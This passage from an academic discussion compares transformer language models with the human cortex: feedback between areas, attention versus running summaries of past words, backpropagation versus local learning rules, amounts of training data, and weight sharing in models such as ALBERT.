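Unlike a transformer during a single pass, the cortex also sends signals backwards, and activity can circulate within an area. Slagter (2023) argues that models of human vision need to treat perception as an active process guided from the top down. When a language model writes text, it feeds each new word back into its first layer, but this loop carries only the finished word and does not let a deep layer correct a shallow one. Granier and Senn suggest that feedback between cortical areas could carry keys and values, and note that the original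 transformer has no such exchange between heads.

**Access to past words.** As Angius, Perconti and colleagues (2025), in *Making sense of transformer success*, explain, the transformer replaced recurrence with attention and receives all its input words at once. It can compare the current word directly with one from hundreds of words earlier. A listener hears words one at a time and has to remember what came before. Linear attention partly closes this gap, because its weighted sum can be rearranged (leaving out the denominator):

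$$\sum_{j}v_j\left(\phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q_i)\right)=\left(\sum_{j}v_j\,\phi(k_j)^{\top}\right)\phi(q_i)$$

One procedure compares the query with every past word. The other needs only a running total, which it updates as each word arrives. If keys and values have 33 numbers each, the total has 1,089 numbers, however long the story is. Both procedures give exactly the same output, so every layer would have the same brain scores under either one. Researchers therefore couldn't use an encoding model based on those outputs to determine whether the brain consults each past word or keeps a summary.

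Transformers learn by backpropagation, which sends an error from the output back through every layer to adjust the weights. Granier and Senn derive learning rules that use signals available near each connection, but they do not work out the neural circuits needed, and they have not tested whether a model would perform as well with these rules. Transformers also learn from far more language than people do. According to Angius and colleagues, Llama 3 learned from 15 trillion tokens, while someone who heard 2.5 words a second for 16 hours a day would hear about one billion words in 20 years. These differences are a serious problem for the claim that brains and transformers learn in the same way. They matter less for a claim about the adult brain, since two systems can learn the same procedure in different ways.

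Most transformers have different weights in every layer and use each layer once per pass, whereas a cortical area uses largely the same connections from one moment to the next. If the same area matches layer 10 soon after a word and layer 30 a little later, it can have separate weights for the two stages, as the transformer does, only if different groups of its neurons carry them out. A better comparison might be a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly, such as ALBERT, a variant of BERT that shares its weights across layers. If ALBERT's repeated applications of the layer matched the timing of brain responses as well as the layers of an otherwise similar model with separate weights, the order in time would not depend on having separate weights for each stage.
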